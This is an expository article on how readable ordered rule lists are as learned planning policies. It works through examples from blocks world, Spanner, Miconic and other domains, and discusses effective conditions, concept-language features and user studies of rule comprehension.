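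Levine and Humphreys' hand-written list lacks rule 3, which they describe as a refinement of rule 4. Rule 3 is a special case of rule 4, so it affects only which object the briefcase goes to first. Suppose the briefcase is in city 1, a book in city 2 belongs in city 1, and a lamp in city 3 belongs in city 2. Rule 3 doesn't allow a trip to the book yet, so the briefcase makes three trips: to city 3 for the lamp, to city 2 to exchange it for the book, and back to city 1. With rule 4 alone, the briefcase might go to the book first and need four trips.

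The measured benefit is small. On the problems with four objects and ten cities, rule 3 led to a shortest plan for two more problems in every hundred and cut the average number of extra steps from 0.28 to 0.25. Breadth-first search always found a shortest plan with either list, but it examined about 62 states per problem with the learned list and 69 with the hand-written one. Still, rule 3 was a useful rule that the researchers had left out of their own list, and they could see what it did by reading the learned one. The other four rules match a set that Pednault published in 1987, according to Galea and colleagues, who later got the same four from L2Plan.

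The program also has no rule for moving the briefcase to a destination of its own. All three rules that move the briefcase do so to transport an object. If the goal includes a destination for the briefcase, the program may therefore deliver every object and then stop. The sample problem that Levine and Humphreys print has no such destination. Galea and colleagues included one in their first set of test problems, and their list has an additional rule at the bottom that moves the briefcase there.

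### Predicting, explaining and editing

These readings let a person predict the program's next action, state its strategy, and work out how to change it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two properties that help explain what each of these requires. A model is *simulatable* if a person can consider all of it at once and work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation.

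Even a person who understands each rule has to simulate the program to predict its next action. They have to test the rules in order against the current state, as in the five-block trace, and know how the program chooses between bindings.

Lipton notes that simulatability can mean either the size of the whole model or the work behind one output. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure these separately for learned policies. They rewrite each policy as a plain sequence of operations, then use its size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading it all and its running time for the effort of working out one action. A decision tree can be large but quick to use, because each decision follows only one path through it. A person simulating a rule list can skip less of it. When rule 6 of the blocks-world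 list applies, they must first have checked that none of the other five does.

To state the strategy, a person must first understand each rule on its own, which requires decomposability. "Well placed" has an obvious meaning, so each rule that uses it does too. When Levine and Humphreys allowed an extra variable in the blocks-world rules, they got very similar results but a slightly less readable list. The person must then see how the rules fit together, which is easy with five or six rules but much harder with the 38 that Fern and colleagues learned for the card game FreeCell. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

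Decomposability helps a person find the rule to edit, but working out the edit's effects takes simulation. Adding a rule at the bottom of the list for the briefcase's own destination is easy to check, because the new rule can act only in states where the list previously gave no action. Deleting rule 4 from the blocks-world list is harder to judge, because it saves a move for one of the three goals above and adds a move for another.

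Experiments with other kinds of readable policy suggest that editing can work well. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), people with basic programming knowledge edited learned programs for three tasks. Performance rose by an average of 97% with up to three edits and 125% with up to five. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues edited tree-shaped programs by hand to correct agents that were pursuing the wrong goal in Atari games.

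People don't always make the edits that improve performance, though. In *Editable XAI* (2026), most participants preferred rules that matched their own reasoning to more accurate rules that an AI had learned, and their results levelled off despite several rounds of editing. Someone tidying L2Plan's blocks-world list might delete rules 4 and 5, since rule 6 covers every case they do. The list would still solve the same problems, but with twenty blocks it would find shortest plans only about as often as the hand-written list does.

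## What the order adds to each rule

The last rule of L2Plan's blocks-world list moves a misplaced block from the top of a tower to the table. Its printed condition fits every state that contains such a block, but the program uses the rule only when none of the five rules above it applies. A reader who reads the rule alone will expect the program to use it far more often than it does.

### The effective condition

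Write C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on for the conditions of the rules from the top down, counting the preconditions of each rule's action as part of its condition. The *effective condition* of rule *i* is then

Eᵢ = Cᵢ and not C₁ and not C₂ and … and not Cᵢ₋₁.

Rule i acts in exactly the states where Eᵢ holds. For the top rule, Eᵢ is just the printed condition. For each later rule, Eᵢ also requires the conditions of all the rules above it to be false. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses the same formula for lists that classify cases, so that a computer can reason about the lists.

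In a planning list the denials are stronger than they look, because the rules contain variables. A rule's condition holds if *some* choice of objects fits it, so it fails only if *no* choice does. In symbols, if φⱼ(**x**) stands for everything that rule *j* requires of its variables **x**, then

Cⱼ = ∃**x** φⱼ(**x**), and not Cⱼ = ∀**x** not φⱼ(**x**).

A printed condition is about a few objects. Its denial is about every object in the problem.

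In the two-rule toy list, dismantle applies if some clear block on top of another is misplaced. Build comes second, so it acts only when every clear block on top of another is well placed, which means that every tower of two or more blocks is already correct from top to bottom. Build's printed condition mentions only the block that moves and its target, but because of the order, a misplaced block in a tower elsewhere on the table also stops it.

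For rule 6 of L2Plan's list, the failure of the other five rules guarantees three things about the state:

- No block that belongs on the table is at the top of a tower.
- No clear block can go straight to its final position on another block.
- Every misplaced block at the top of a tower is in a tower of exactly two, and the block beneath it is misplaced as well.

A person could write into each rule the requirement that all earlier rules fail, so that its position no longer mattered, but the list would quickly become long. Suppose that every rule has three true-or-false conditions and no variables. A rule fails if any of its conditions is false, so there are three ways for it to fail, and five rules can fail in 3⁵ = 243 combinations of ways. The sixth rule could therefore turn into 243 rules, each with the original three conditions plus the negation of one condition from each of the five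 earlier rules. In general, with *k* conditions per rule, rule *i* can turn into *k*ⁱ⁻¹ rules. This is an upper limit, since some combinations contradict themselves and others overlap.

Checking the sixth rule in one known state is much less work, because the reader only has to find one false condition in each rule above it. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) measures the size of an explanation for a single output by counting the conditions of the rule that fired and of all the rules above it, then adding one for the output. The size for the sixth rule in the example is 19, but it would be 4 if the same rule belonged to an unordered set.

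### Exceptions and defaults

The order also saves space, because a general rule can stay short if its exceptions are higher up. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with eight items that have to be sorted into "yes" and "no" by their features. This list sorts them correctly:

```
if A then yes
else if B then no
else if C then yes
else no
```

Some items with feature B should get "yes", but all of those also have A, so the first line deals with them. Without an order, each rule has to exclude the exceptions itself:

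```
if A then yes
if C and not B then yes
if B and not A then no
if not A and not C then no
```

If each condition and each output counts as one, the list has a size of 7 and the unordered set has a size of 11. No smaller unordered set sorts the eight items. Yu and colleagues give 7 as the smallest size for a list, but "if A then yes, else if C and not B then yes, else no" also works and has a size of 6. Its last line has no condition and covers four of the eight items.

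To find out how typical this is, Yu and colleagues learned lists and sets from 71 public datasets. Some of the models had to classify every training item correctly. Others, which they call sparse, could make mistakes if that made them smaller. The table gives average sizes:

| | Ordered lists | Unordered sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training errors: whole model | 9.1 | 23.3 |
| No training errors: one explanation | 7.0 | 3.3 |
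| Sparse: whole model | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Sparse: one explanation | 2.1 | 3.4 |

With no errors allowed, the lists were less than half the size of the sets, but explaining a single output took about twice as many conditions. Among sparse models, the lists were smaller and also needed fewer conditions to explain an output. This is weak evidence about longer lists, because the average sparse list was smaller than a single one-condition rule with a default line below it, which has a size of 3. The sparse averages for lists and sets also cover different datasets, because the two methods finished within the time limit on different ones.

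The order also helps someone following a policy step by step, because they can stop at the first rule that applies. With an unordered set, they must check the remaining rules too, since another might also apply and recommend something else.

### Why the Spanner list picks up tools first

Yang and colleagues print a list of three rules for the Spanner domain, in which getting two of the rules in the wrong order can make the goal unreachable. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, reused the problems to test whether GPT-4 could write planning programs. They describe the domain as a one-way corridor with spanners and nuts along it. An agent walks down the corridor and has to tighten the nuts, and it can use each spanner only once. With simpler variable names, the list is:

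```
1. if the agent is at x and carries a usable spanner s,
   and a loose nut n is at x
   then tighten n with s

2. if the agent is at x, a usable spanner s is at x,
   and a nut n is loose
   then pick up s

3. if the agent is at x, x links to y, and a loose nut n is at y
   then walk to y
```

Each rule also requires tightening *n* to be part of the goal.

Suppose the agent starts at the first location, where there is one spanner, and the only nut is at the next location. The table compares the printed list with one that has rules 2 and 3 the other way round:

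| Step | Printed order | Walking before picking up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | picks up the spanner | walks to the nut |
| 2 | walks to the nut | no rule applies |
| 3 | tightens the nut | – |

In the altered list, the walking rule applies at once because the next location has a loose nut. The agent arrives without a spanner and can't go back for the one it left behind. This is a *dead end*, a state from which no sequence of actions can reach the goal.

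The printed walking rule doesn't mention spanners, so the protection must come from its effective condition. The walking rule applies only if the pick-up rule has failed, and the pick-up rule requires a loose nut somewhere and a usable spanner at the agent's location. Since the walking rule also requires a loose nut, the pick-up rule can only have failed for lack of a spanner. The unwritten condition is therefore that no usable spanner is left at the agent's location. When two rules share a condition, the later rule's effective condition doesn't have to cover the case where the shared condition is false, so it is often much shorter than the worst case of 243 combinations would suggest.

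The tightening rule must have failed as well. Either there is no loose nut at the agent's location, or the agent has no usable spanner to tighten it with. In the second case the agent leaves behind a loose nut that it can never come back to. By then it has picked up every spanner on its way and used each one on a nut. If it started with none, that part of the corridor had more nuts than spanners, and no plan could have tightened them all, so the nut left loose is not a sign of a flaw in the list.

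The walking rule relies on the order because no single rule in PG3's language can express the condition it is missing, that no spanner is at *x*. Adding "*s* is not at *x*" would require only that some spanner is somewhere else, because a rule applies if any one binding fits. The condition has to cover all spanners, and Yang and colleagues note that their rules cannot express "for all".

Even in order, the rules send the agent only to a location with a loose nut. If the next location has only a spanner and the nuts are further on, no rule applies and the run stops. All ten of PG3's Spanner lists solved all their test problems, so the printed list can't have met that situation in testing. Yang and colleagues place the nuts in a shed at the end of the corridor, while Silver and colleagues spread them along it. In a long corridor, the printed list suits only the second description, unless the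 links also join distant locations.

### A lift that goes down without a destination

In the Miconic domain, lifts take passengers to their floors. Silver and colleagues explain that a problem can have several buildings, each with its own lift. The list that Yang and colleagues print has five rules. Here *p* is a passenger, *f* and *g* are floors, and "unserved" means that the passenger has not yet been delivered:

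```
1. if p is aboard, the lift is at f, and p's destination is f
   then p gets out

2. if p is aboard and unserved, the lift is at f, g is above f,
   and p's destination is g
   then go up to g

3. if p is aboard and unserved, the lift is at f, and g is below f
   then go down to g

4. if p is unserved, the lift is at f, and p's starting floor is f
   then p gets in

5. if p is unserved, the lift is at f, g is above f,
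   and p's starting floor is g
   then go up to g
```

Rule 3 looks like a mistake. Rule 2 moves the lift up to the passenger's destination, but rule 3 moves it down to any lower floor. Yang and colleagues still describe the policy as moving the lift up or down depending on where the destination is.

The effective condition explains most of this. When rule 3 acts, rule 1 has failed, so nobody aboard wants to get out at the current floor. Rule 2 has also failed, so nobody aboard wants to go up. Everyone aboard must therefore want to go down, so down is the right direction. But nothing determines how far the lift should go, so the program uses the first lower floor in its fixed order of objects.

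Take a building with five floors. The lift starts on floor 1, and Ann is waiting on floor 4 to go to floor 3:

| Step | Lift before the step | Rule | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | on floor 1, empty | 5 | goes up to 4 |
| 2 | on floor 4, empty | 4 | Ann gets in |
| 3 | on floor 4 with Ann | 3 | goes down to 1 |
| 4 | on floor 1 with Ann | 2 | goes up to 3 |
| 5 | on floor 3 with Ann | 1 | Ann gets out |

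The lift goes past Ann's floor and has to come back, which adds one action, but she still gets there. If the lift stops above her floor, rule 3 applies again, and if it stops below, rule 2 takes it straight to the right floor.

The order also restricts rule 4 to states where no unserved passenger is aboard. An unserved passenger aboard wants to get out at the current floor, go up or go down, and one of the first three rules covers each case. The lift therefore carries one passenger at a time, even if several are waiting on the same floor with the same destination. A reader could easily miss this, because the printed rule doesn't require the lift to be empty.

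None of rule 3's conditions connects the passenger with the lift that moves. When there are several buildings, a passenger going down in one can therefore cause the lift in another to go down first, if the other building's floors come earlier in the program's order.

A more serious problem seems to arise when a second passenger is waiting. Suppose Bob is on floor 2 and wants to go to floor 5. After Ann gets out on floor 3, the lift is empty and Bob is below it. Rules 1 to 3 need someone aboard, rule 4 needs someone waiting on floor 3, and rule 5 only moves the lift up, so no rule applies and the run fails. Fetching Bob first doesn't help, because the lift then ends up on floor 5 with Ann still waiting below it on floor 4.

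Yet PG3's lists solved every test problem in this domain, and those problems had up to ten passengers per building. Yang and colleagues point out that the lift always starts on the ground floor, which explains why the first trip to a passenger never has to go down, but it doesn't explain the later trips. A descent triggered from another building could sometimes bring an empty lift back down, but some of the test problems could have just one building. The list would also work if everyone were going to the ground floor, but then rule 2 would be unnecessary.

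This leaves the full score unexplained. Yang and colleagues give the numbers of buildings, floors and passengers in the test problems but not the passengers' starting floors and destinations. Perhaps no one in those problems was ever left waiting below an empty lift, or perhaps the printed list differs from the one the program ran. The printed rules alone don't establish that the learned policy fails. Running it on the problem with Ann and Bob would show whether it does.

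### Can a rule ever act?

With Ann and Bob, the reader works through the rules for a particular state. It is harder to find out whether a certain kind of state exists, such as one in which the bottom rule acts. Sometimes comparing two rules is enough to show that one of them never acts. Moving rule 6 of L2Plan's blocks-world list above rules 4 and 5, for example, would stop those two from ever acting, because rule 6 covers all their cases. But several rules can together block a later rule that none of them blocks alone. If one rule applies whenever A is true and another whenever A is false, no rule below them can ever act.

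Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that, for rule lists that classify cases by their features, deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete. Running the list on such an input quickly confirms that it produces the output, but finding one is as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a formula true.

The proof turns each clause into a rule that gives the output "no" when the clause is false. The formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*)", for example, becomes:

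```
if not a and not b then no
else if a and not b then no
else yes
```

An input gets "yes" only if it makes both clauses true, so anyone who can tell whether the list ever gives "yes" can tell whether the formula has a solution. The last line has no printed condition, but its effective condition is the whole formula.

No polynomial-time method can answer this question for every ordered list unless P = NP, though some lists may still be easy to analyse. The same question is easy for decision trees and unordered rule sets, because a program can look at one path or one rule at a time.

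The order can also make the rule that fired a poor explanation of the output. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give an example with five features, each with the value 0, 1 or 2:

```
if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 then no
else if x3 is not 1 then yes
else no
```

Suppose all five features are 1. The first rule fires and the output is "no". The obvious explanation is that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, which is sufficient whatever the other values are. It is also sufficient that *x*₃ is 1, because then the second rule can't fire and both of the remaining lines give "no". This second explanation is shorter, and it relies on a feature that doesn't appear in the first rule.

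Someone who wants a "yes" has to change *x*₃ together with either *x*₁ or *x*₂. Changing *x*₁ alone still gives "no", because the default line then applies and its result is also "no". The other two features never affect the result.

Finding a sufficient explanation from which nothing can be left out is also hard. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that no polynomial-time method exists for lists unless P = NP, whereas such methods exist for decision trees. They prove that the problem is also hard for unordered sets, so giving up the order doesn't solve it.

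In practice, computers can explain rule lists quickly. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva learned 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules from 72 datasets. Using a satisfiability solver on a laptop, they found every minimal explanation for every item in the data within half an hour per list. A single explanation took negligible time. So a person who can read each rule in a long list may still need software to explain the list.

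These results are about classifiers without variables, but they partly carry over to policies. A planning list can express such a classifier by using facts that mention no objects as the features. So if any set of facts counts as a possible state, telling whether a planning rule can ever act is at least as hard as telling whether a classifier rule can.

Real domains differ from this in several ways. They exclude many sets of facts, such as two blocks each on top of the other, which can make a particular list easier to analyse. However, the analysis may also have to check whether the agent can reach a given state, which is itself a planning problem. Planning is PSPACE-hard, as Hofmann and Geffner (2024) note in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP. A policy for any number of blocks also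 has to cover infinitely many states, while a satisfiability solver can handle only one fixed number of objects at a time.

In policies too, the rule that fired can differ from a sufficient explanation. Suppose that rule 5 of L2Plan's list moves the top block of a three-block tower to the table, and that every other block in the problem is on the table by itself. Rule 5 requires the tower to have at least three blocks, but rule 4 or rule 6 would have moved the same block to the table from a two-block tower if the block was still misplaced and had nowhere better to go.

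### Rules that need no order

A reader can understand each rule in an unordered set on its own, but an item may match no rule or match two rules that disagree. Yu and colleagues count the item as misclassified in either case, and a learner has to prevent both.

In planning, disagreement between rules can be harmless because several actions are often equally good. The unordered rules that Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner developed for general policies make use of this. As Hofmann and Geffner describe them, each rule has the form *C* ↦ *E*, where *C* is a set of conditions on features of the state and *E* describes how the features should change, without naming an action. A feature is either a true-or-false property or a count. The program may take any action whose effect matches at least one rule, and features that *E* doesn't mention have to stay the same.

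A toy version for the Spanner domain needs four counts. Let *s* be the number of usable spanners at the agent's location, *c* the number of usable spanners it carries, *n* the number of loose nuts at its location, and *d* the number of locations ahead.

| Condition | Change | Matching action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *s* > 0 | *s* goes down, *c* goes up | pick up a spanner |
| *n* > 0 and *c* > 0 | *n* and *c* go down | tighten a nut |
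| *s* = 0 and *n* = 0 | *d* goes down, *s* and *n* may change | walk on |

These rules work in any order. The condition *s* = 0 makes explicit that no usable spanners are left here, which PG3's list only implied through the position of the walking rule. If the agent can either pick up a spanner or tighten a nut, it may do either first. The rules also let it walk past a location without any nuts, where PG3's list would stop.

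The reader must instead know the domain's actions well enough to tell which one decreases *s*. Since the program may choose any permitted action, the policy solves a problem only if every permitted run reaches the goal. An ordered list with a fixed order of bindings allows only one run from each starting state. The counts must also be available as features before anyone can write or learn rules that use them.

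For domains where an action can have several possible outcomes, Hofmann and Geffner add a separate set of constraints that describe states to avoid. The program may take an action if at least one possible outcome matches a rule and no possible outcome matches a constraint. A written constraint is harder to overlook than the order of the rules. PG3's Spanner list keeps the agent out of a dead end only by placing one rule above another, and a person tidying the list could undo that without noticing.

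### Orders that have a meaning

Another approach keeps the order but gives it a meaning. In a *falling rule list*, which Wang and Rudin introduced in *Falling Rule Lists* (2015), each rule gives a probability, and the probabilities never rise from one rule to the next. They designed the format for medicine, where doctors want to deal with the highest-risk patients first. A doctor interested only in those patients can stop after the top few rules. MOOSE's ranks, which count the steps left to the goal, also give a rule's position a meaning.

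The requirement limits which lists a learner can produce. Wang and Rudin found that it sometimes reduced accuracy, though generally not by much. *Directional Decision Lists* (Goessling and Kang, 2015) proposes a weaker requirement that is easier to satisfy when a program adds one rule at a time. Each rule only has to give a higher probability than the average for the cases that remain after it. If the user needs only a yes-or-no answer and every rule points to "yes", the order doesn't matter, because the answer is "yes" if any of the conditions holds.

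Even then, a rule can mislead a reader who ignores the order. Goessling and Kang ran their method on data about the Titanic to find groups of people who were likely to die. The first three rules were for adult men, third-class passengers, and adults in second class. The third rule covers only women, because the adult men in second class have already matched the first. The method also requires only that these women were more likely to die than the people not covered by the first three rules, so most of them may have survived.

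A falling list can mislead in the same way. Wang and Rudin print one for judging whether a breast tumour is malignant:

| Condition | Risk of malignancy | Patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| irregular shape, age 60 or over | 85% | 230 |
| spiculated (spiky) margin, age 45 or over | 78% | 64 |
| ill-defined margin, age 60 or over | 69% | 39 |
| irregular shape | 63% | 153 |
| lobular shape, density 2 or more | 40% | 63 |
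| round shape, age 60 or over | 26% | 46 |
| everyone else | 10% | 366 |

The 63% risk in the fourth line applies only to patients with irregular tumours who are under 45, or who are 45 to 59 and don't have a spiculated margin. Patients of 60 or over with irregular tumours match the first line, and those from 45 to 59 with spiculated margins match the second. The first and fourth lines together cover 383 patients with irregular tumours, and their average risk is about three in four. A doctor who read only the fourth line would underestimate the risk for a 70-year-old with an irregular tumour by more than twenty percentage points.

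## How the vocabulary of the rules limits what can be read

To read a rule list, a person has to understand its terms as well as its order. Much of the difficulty in L2Plan's blocks-world list comes from the term "well placed", which appears seven times, in five of the six rules.

### What "well placed" adds to a rule

Levine and Humphreys define the term by two cases. A block is well placed if

- it is on the table and the goal also puts it there, or
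- it is on the block that the goal puts it on, and every block beneath it is well placed.

The second case uses the term it defines, so the definition is *recursive*. To apply it, the reader starts at the bottom of a tower and works up. If one block is wrong, every block above it is also wrong.

People supplied this definition to L2Plan as a support predicate, and the program learned only where to use it. Martín and Geffner point out that Khardon's blocks-world lists relied on four such predicates, and that this kind of knowledge may be as hard to provide as the policy itself. Some domains can do without support predicates, such as the briefcase domain, for which Levine and Humphreys supplied none.

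L2Plan's second rule moves a block x from the table onto a well-placed block z. If the rule could use only the domain's own predicates, its condition on z would depend on how high z is:

```
z on the table:    on-table(z), and the goal contains on-table(z)

z on one block:    on(z, v), on-table(v),
                   and the goal contains on(z, v) and on-table(v)

z on two blocks:   on(z, v), on(v, w), on-table(w),
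                   and the goal contains on(z, v), on(v, w)
                   and on-table(w)
```

Each possible height of z needs its own rule. With twenty blocks, there are 19 possible heights, and the longest rule has 38 conditions about z's tower alone. Problems with more blocks need more rules, so no finite list written this way covers every number of blocks. The condition "not well-placed(x)" causes a similar problem, because the misplaced block may be x itself or any block beneath it.

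### Terms that a program builds

Martín and Geffner wanted the program to build such terms itself. They wrote its rules in a *concept language*, a logic for defining classes of objects from basic predicates. A rule in this language has a simple form: if any object belongs to class C, perform action a on it. Each basic predicate comes in two versions, marked *s* for the current state and *g* for the goal. The main ways of combining them are:

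| Expression | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ¬C | every object outside class C |
| C ∧ D | objects in both classes |
| ∀R.C | objects for which everything they are related to by R is in C |
| R = Q | objects that R and Q relate to exactly the same things |
| R⁻¹ | the relation R in reverse, such as "is under" for "is on" |
| R* | a chain of R steps, such as "is above" for "is on" |

The number of possible classes grows exponentially with their length, so Martín and Geffner kept them short. That still left 240,381 classes. With three actions, the program had 721,143 candidate rules to test on 1,086 examples, all from problems with five blocks.

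The third rule in the resulting list picks up a clear block that belongs to this class:

`(∀ on_g. (∀ on_g*. (on_g = on_s))) ∧ (∀ on_g. clear_s)`

If a block's *target* is the block that the goal puts it on, the formula can be read from the inside out:

| Part | What it requires of a block |
| --- | --- |
| `on_g = on_s` | it is on the right block, or is on no block and has no target |
| `∀ on_g*. (on_g = on_s)` | the blocks that belong beneath it all meet the first requirement |
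| `∀ on_g. (∀ on_g*. …)` | its target meets the second requirement |
| `∀ on_g. clear_s` | its target is clear |

Martín and Geffner translate the whole formula as the blocks whose target is clear and well placed, and call this the "next needed block". The rule therefore picks up a block that can go straight to its final position. Rules 2 and 3 of L2Plan's list follow the same idea, but Martín and Geffner did not have to define "well placed" for their program.

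They also remark that understanding the rules "requires some familiarity with concept languages". Learning the symbols is only part of this, because the formula and its English translation can differ in special cases. Suppose that blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and the goal is to have A on B, B on C, and C on the table. Only B should move next. Taken literally, though, the formula fits all three blocks:

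- It fits B, as it should.
- It fits A, because Martín and Geffner define a chain as one or more steps. The formula then checks C, which belongs beneath A's target, but not the target itself. B is still in the wrong place.
- It fits C, because C has no target. A statement about all of a block's targets is trivially true if there are none.

The program can't often have picked up the wrong block, because its plans for the five-block problems it solved averaged 10.17 steps, and the shortest possible plans averaged 10.16. Either the program counted a chain of zero steps, which would exclude A, or other conditions in the rule prevented the wrong choice. A requirement that some target exists would exclude C, but Martín and Geffner's language has no symbol for "some". It has to be written as "not all are not", which uses up two more symbols of the permitted length.

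*Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2002) uses a different concept language that avoids both problems. Its chains can have zero steps, and its basic way of relating objects means "some". `con-table` is the class of blocks that are on the table and belong there. `(con* con-table)` adds the blocks stacked correctly on top of them, and `(gon (con* con-table))` is the class of blocks that belong directly on one of those. In the example, this last class contains only B.

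A restricted language also limits what a program can learn. In two domains where vehicles deliver packages but sometimes fail to arrive, Yoon and colleagues gave their program two extra concepts: packages not yet at their goal, and packages going to the same city as one already in the chosen vehicle. The average success rate rose from 93% to 99% in one domain and from 85% to 94% in the other. The researchers' hand-written policies, which used a richer language, solved every test problem.

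### Features written by a language model

A program that lists every possible term has to stop at short ones. According to *Learning General Policies From Examples*, methods that search for the best combination of features could handle a few hundred features at most. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, in *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, have a language model write the features and rules instead, while other software checks them on training problems and returns the cases where they fail. The rules are unordered, like the Spanner rules in the previous section, and describe how features should change. The features can be very long, even when there are only a few rules:

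| Domain | Rules | Features | Symbols in the longest feature | Symbols in all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferry | 4 | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| Delivery | 4 | 6 | 18 | 74 |
| Blocks world | 9 | 11 | 53 | 198 |
| Driverlog | 22 | 28 | 31 | 462 |
| Floortile | 11 | 12 | 100 | 465 |

The Delivery policy is still easy to follow. A truck unloads a package at its destination, drives towards the destination if it is carrying a package, picks up a package if there is one at its location, and otherwise drives towards the nearest package that needs delivering.

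The 53-symbol blocks-world feature takes more work. The language model gave it the label "ready blocks whose goal support is clear and safe to use now". The formula spells out four times that a block has a target but is not on it. With the word "displaced" for such blocks, the feature counts the blocks x that meet all these conditions:

- x is clear and displaced.
- Its target is clear and not displaced.
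- No block beneath the target is displaced.
- No displaced block belongs on any of the blocks beneath the target.

The last condition explains part of what "safe" means. Suppose the goal is A on B and C on D, and D is currently on B, with A and C on the table. The first three conditions would allow C to be moved onto D. But D has to come off B before A can go there, and putting C on D first would only add work.

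A reader can also see here, though not from the label, that this policy can build towers without the goal specifying what goes at the bottom. If D were on another block, E, that the goal doesn't mention, the feature would count C as ready at once. L2Plan's list would not build on D, because D would not be well placed by Levine and Humphreys' definition.

The translation still doesn't establish which block will move. The rule that uses the feature requires at least one ready block, but it permits any move that reduces the number of displaced blocks, as long as three other counts stay at zero. The reader has to decode those three features to see that they exclude every unsafe target, and that the block that moves must therefore be a ready one.

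Most readers will probably rely on the feature labels, which can be wrong. In Driverlog, drivers use trucks to deliver packages and may have destinations of their own. One feature is labelled as the distance from a driver's truck to "that driver's goal", but its formula measures the distance to the nearest destination of anyone who is driving, so it can be zero when a driver has reached only someone else's destination. Readers who trust the label would therefore miss why, according to Drexler and colleagues, the policy fails to generalise: their distance features can't tie each driver to the right destination.

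Some of the length is also unnecessary. One Floortile feature uses the reverse of the reverse of "up", which is "up", and the Driverlog policy contains the same rule twice.

### Variables, names and actions

Smaller choices also affect how easily a person can follow a rule, such as whether it has variables that don't appear in its action. L2Plan's action for moving the briefcase mentions the briefcase and two cities, but the reason for the trip is an object, so the last three briefcase rules need an extra variable. Someone who sees the briefcase go from city 1 to city 3 still has to work out which object made the rule apply. Levine and Humphreys found one of L2Plan's blocks-world lists slightly less readable because of such variables.

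Rule names can help too. The first rule of L2Plan's blocks-world list is called `GenRule_8949` in the original. The hand-written list contains the same rule under the name `make_well_placed_block_3`. The descriptive name doesn't affect the program, but the reader can learn the rule's purpose from it if it is accurate.

The size of the actions also matters. Martín and Geffner split each move into picking up a block and putting it down, so that every action involves only one block, and a reader therefore has to combine two rules to understand one move. Their first rule puts the held block on its target if the target is clear and is above the same blocks as in the goal. The rule seems to allow building on a tower whose blocks are in the wrong order. Martín and Geffner note that this won't happen if the rules for picking up blocks choose the right blocks.

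MOOSE's rules have the opposite problem. A single rule may cover fetching an object, carrying it to its destination and putting it down, which makes the rule's purpose obvious, but the reader has to work out the states in between.

### Moving complexity into definitions

Longer feature definitions can make the rules shorter. The nine rules of Drexler and colleagues' blocks-world policy have 45 conditions in total, because each rule repeats that the features tested by earlier rules are zero. An ordered list would need only nine, one per rule. The increase from nine to 45 is far smaller than the worst case in the previous section, because each rule's main condition is a single feature. But a reader of the ordered list would still have to understand the 198 symbols in those features.

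Naming a formula shortens the features if the formula occurs often. The formula for "displaced" has eight symbols and occurs 13 times in the policy's features, so naming it would cut the total from 198 symbols to 107, or 115 including the definition. Even then, the feature for ready blocks would have 25 symbols, and the reader would still have to understand the definition of "displaced" before using the features that contain it.

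This makes it hard to compare policies by length. In L2Plan's list, "well placed" is one condition, while Martín and Geffner's program has to build it out of several symbols. Yoon and colleagues deliberately give their program a similar shortcut by treating "on the right block" as a single basic term when they measure a concept's complexity, although it combines one relation from the state with another from the goal. In the extreme case, a predicate good-move(x, y) would reduce a blocks-world policy to one rule: if good-move(x, y), move x onto y. The entire policy would then be in the predicate's definition, and if a neural network computed the predicate, there might be no definition that a person could read.

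A reasonable reply is that people need to learn a definition only once. A reader who understands "well placed" can use it in all five of the L2Plan rules that contain it, and then in other lists. Khardon used the same idea in the 1990s under the name "in place", and *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026) still uses the number of well-placed blocks as an example feature. If an expert has checked such a definition, other readers don't have to work through it again. The reply is less convincing for the feature that counts ready blocks, since a reader may never meet it outside that one policy.

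Reuse also works only if the definition stays the same. For Levine and Humphreys, a block on the table is well placed only if the goal explicitly puts it there. In Martín and Geffner's formula, a block on the table is also well placed if the goal doesn't mention it. A reader who applied the first definition to the second list would wrongly expect the program not to build on such a block.

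## What studies of people show about understanding rules

Readers may overlook what a rule's position adds to its condition, or misunderstand a term such as "well placed", but only an experiment can show how often they do. Researchers who publish readable policies seldom run such experiments. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that researchers usually print a few programs and claim that people can interpret them. Many of the existing experiments used classifiers, whose rules sort patients or customers into groups.

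### Ordered lists against unordered sets

In 2016, researchers at Stanford University made the most direct comparison by testing 47 students from a data-mining course, all of whom knew how if-then-else statements work. Each student saw either an ordered list or an unordered set of rules for diagnosing six diseases. A program had learned the rules from the records of about 150,000 patients. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain symptoms were enough to diagnose a disease, and wrote two short descriptions of the patients who, according to the rules, have a particular disease.

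| | Ordered list | Unordered set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct descriptions | 17% | 81% |
| Time for a correct description | 397 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Length of a correct description | 121 words | 31 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 82% | 97% |
| Time for a true-or-false answer | 36 seconds | 28 seconds |

A common mistake with the list was to explain a rule without mentioning that the earlier rules had to fail. Some students also mentioned other diseases in their descriptions, for example by writing that a patient without lung cancer is likely to have depression. With both formats, students sometimes explained only one rule when several led to the same disease.

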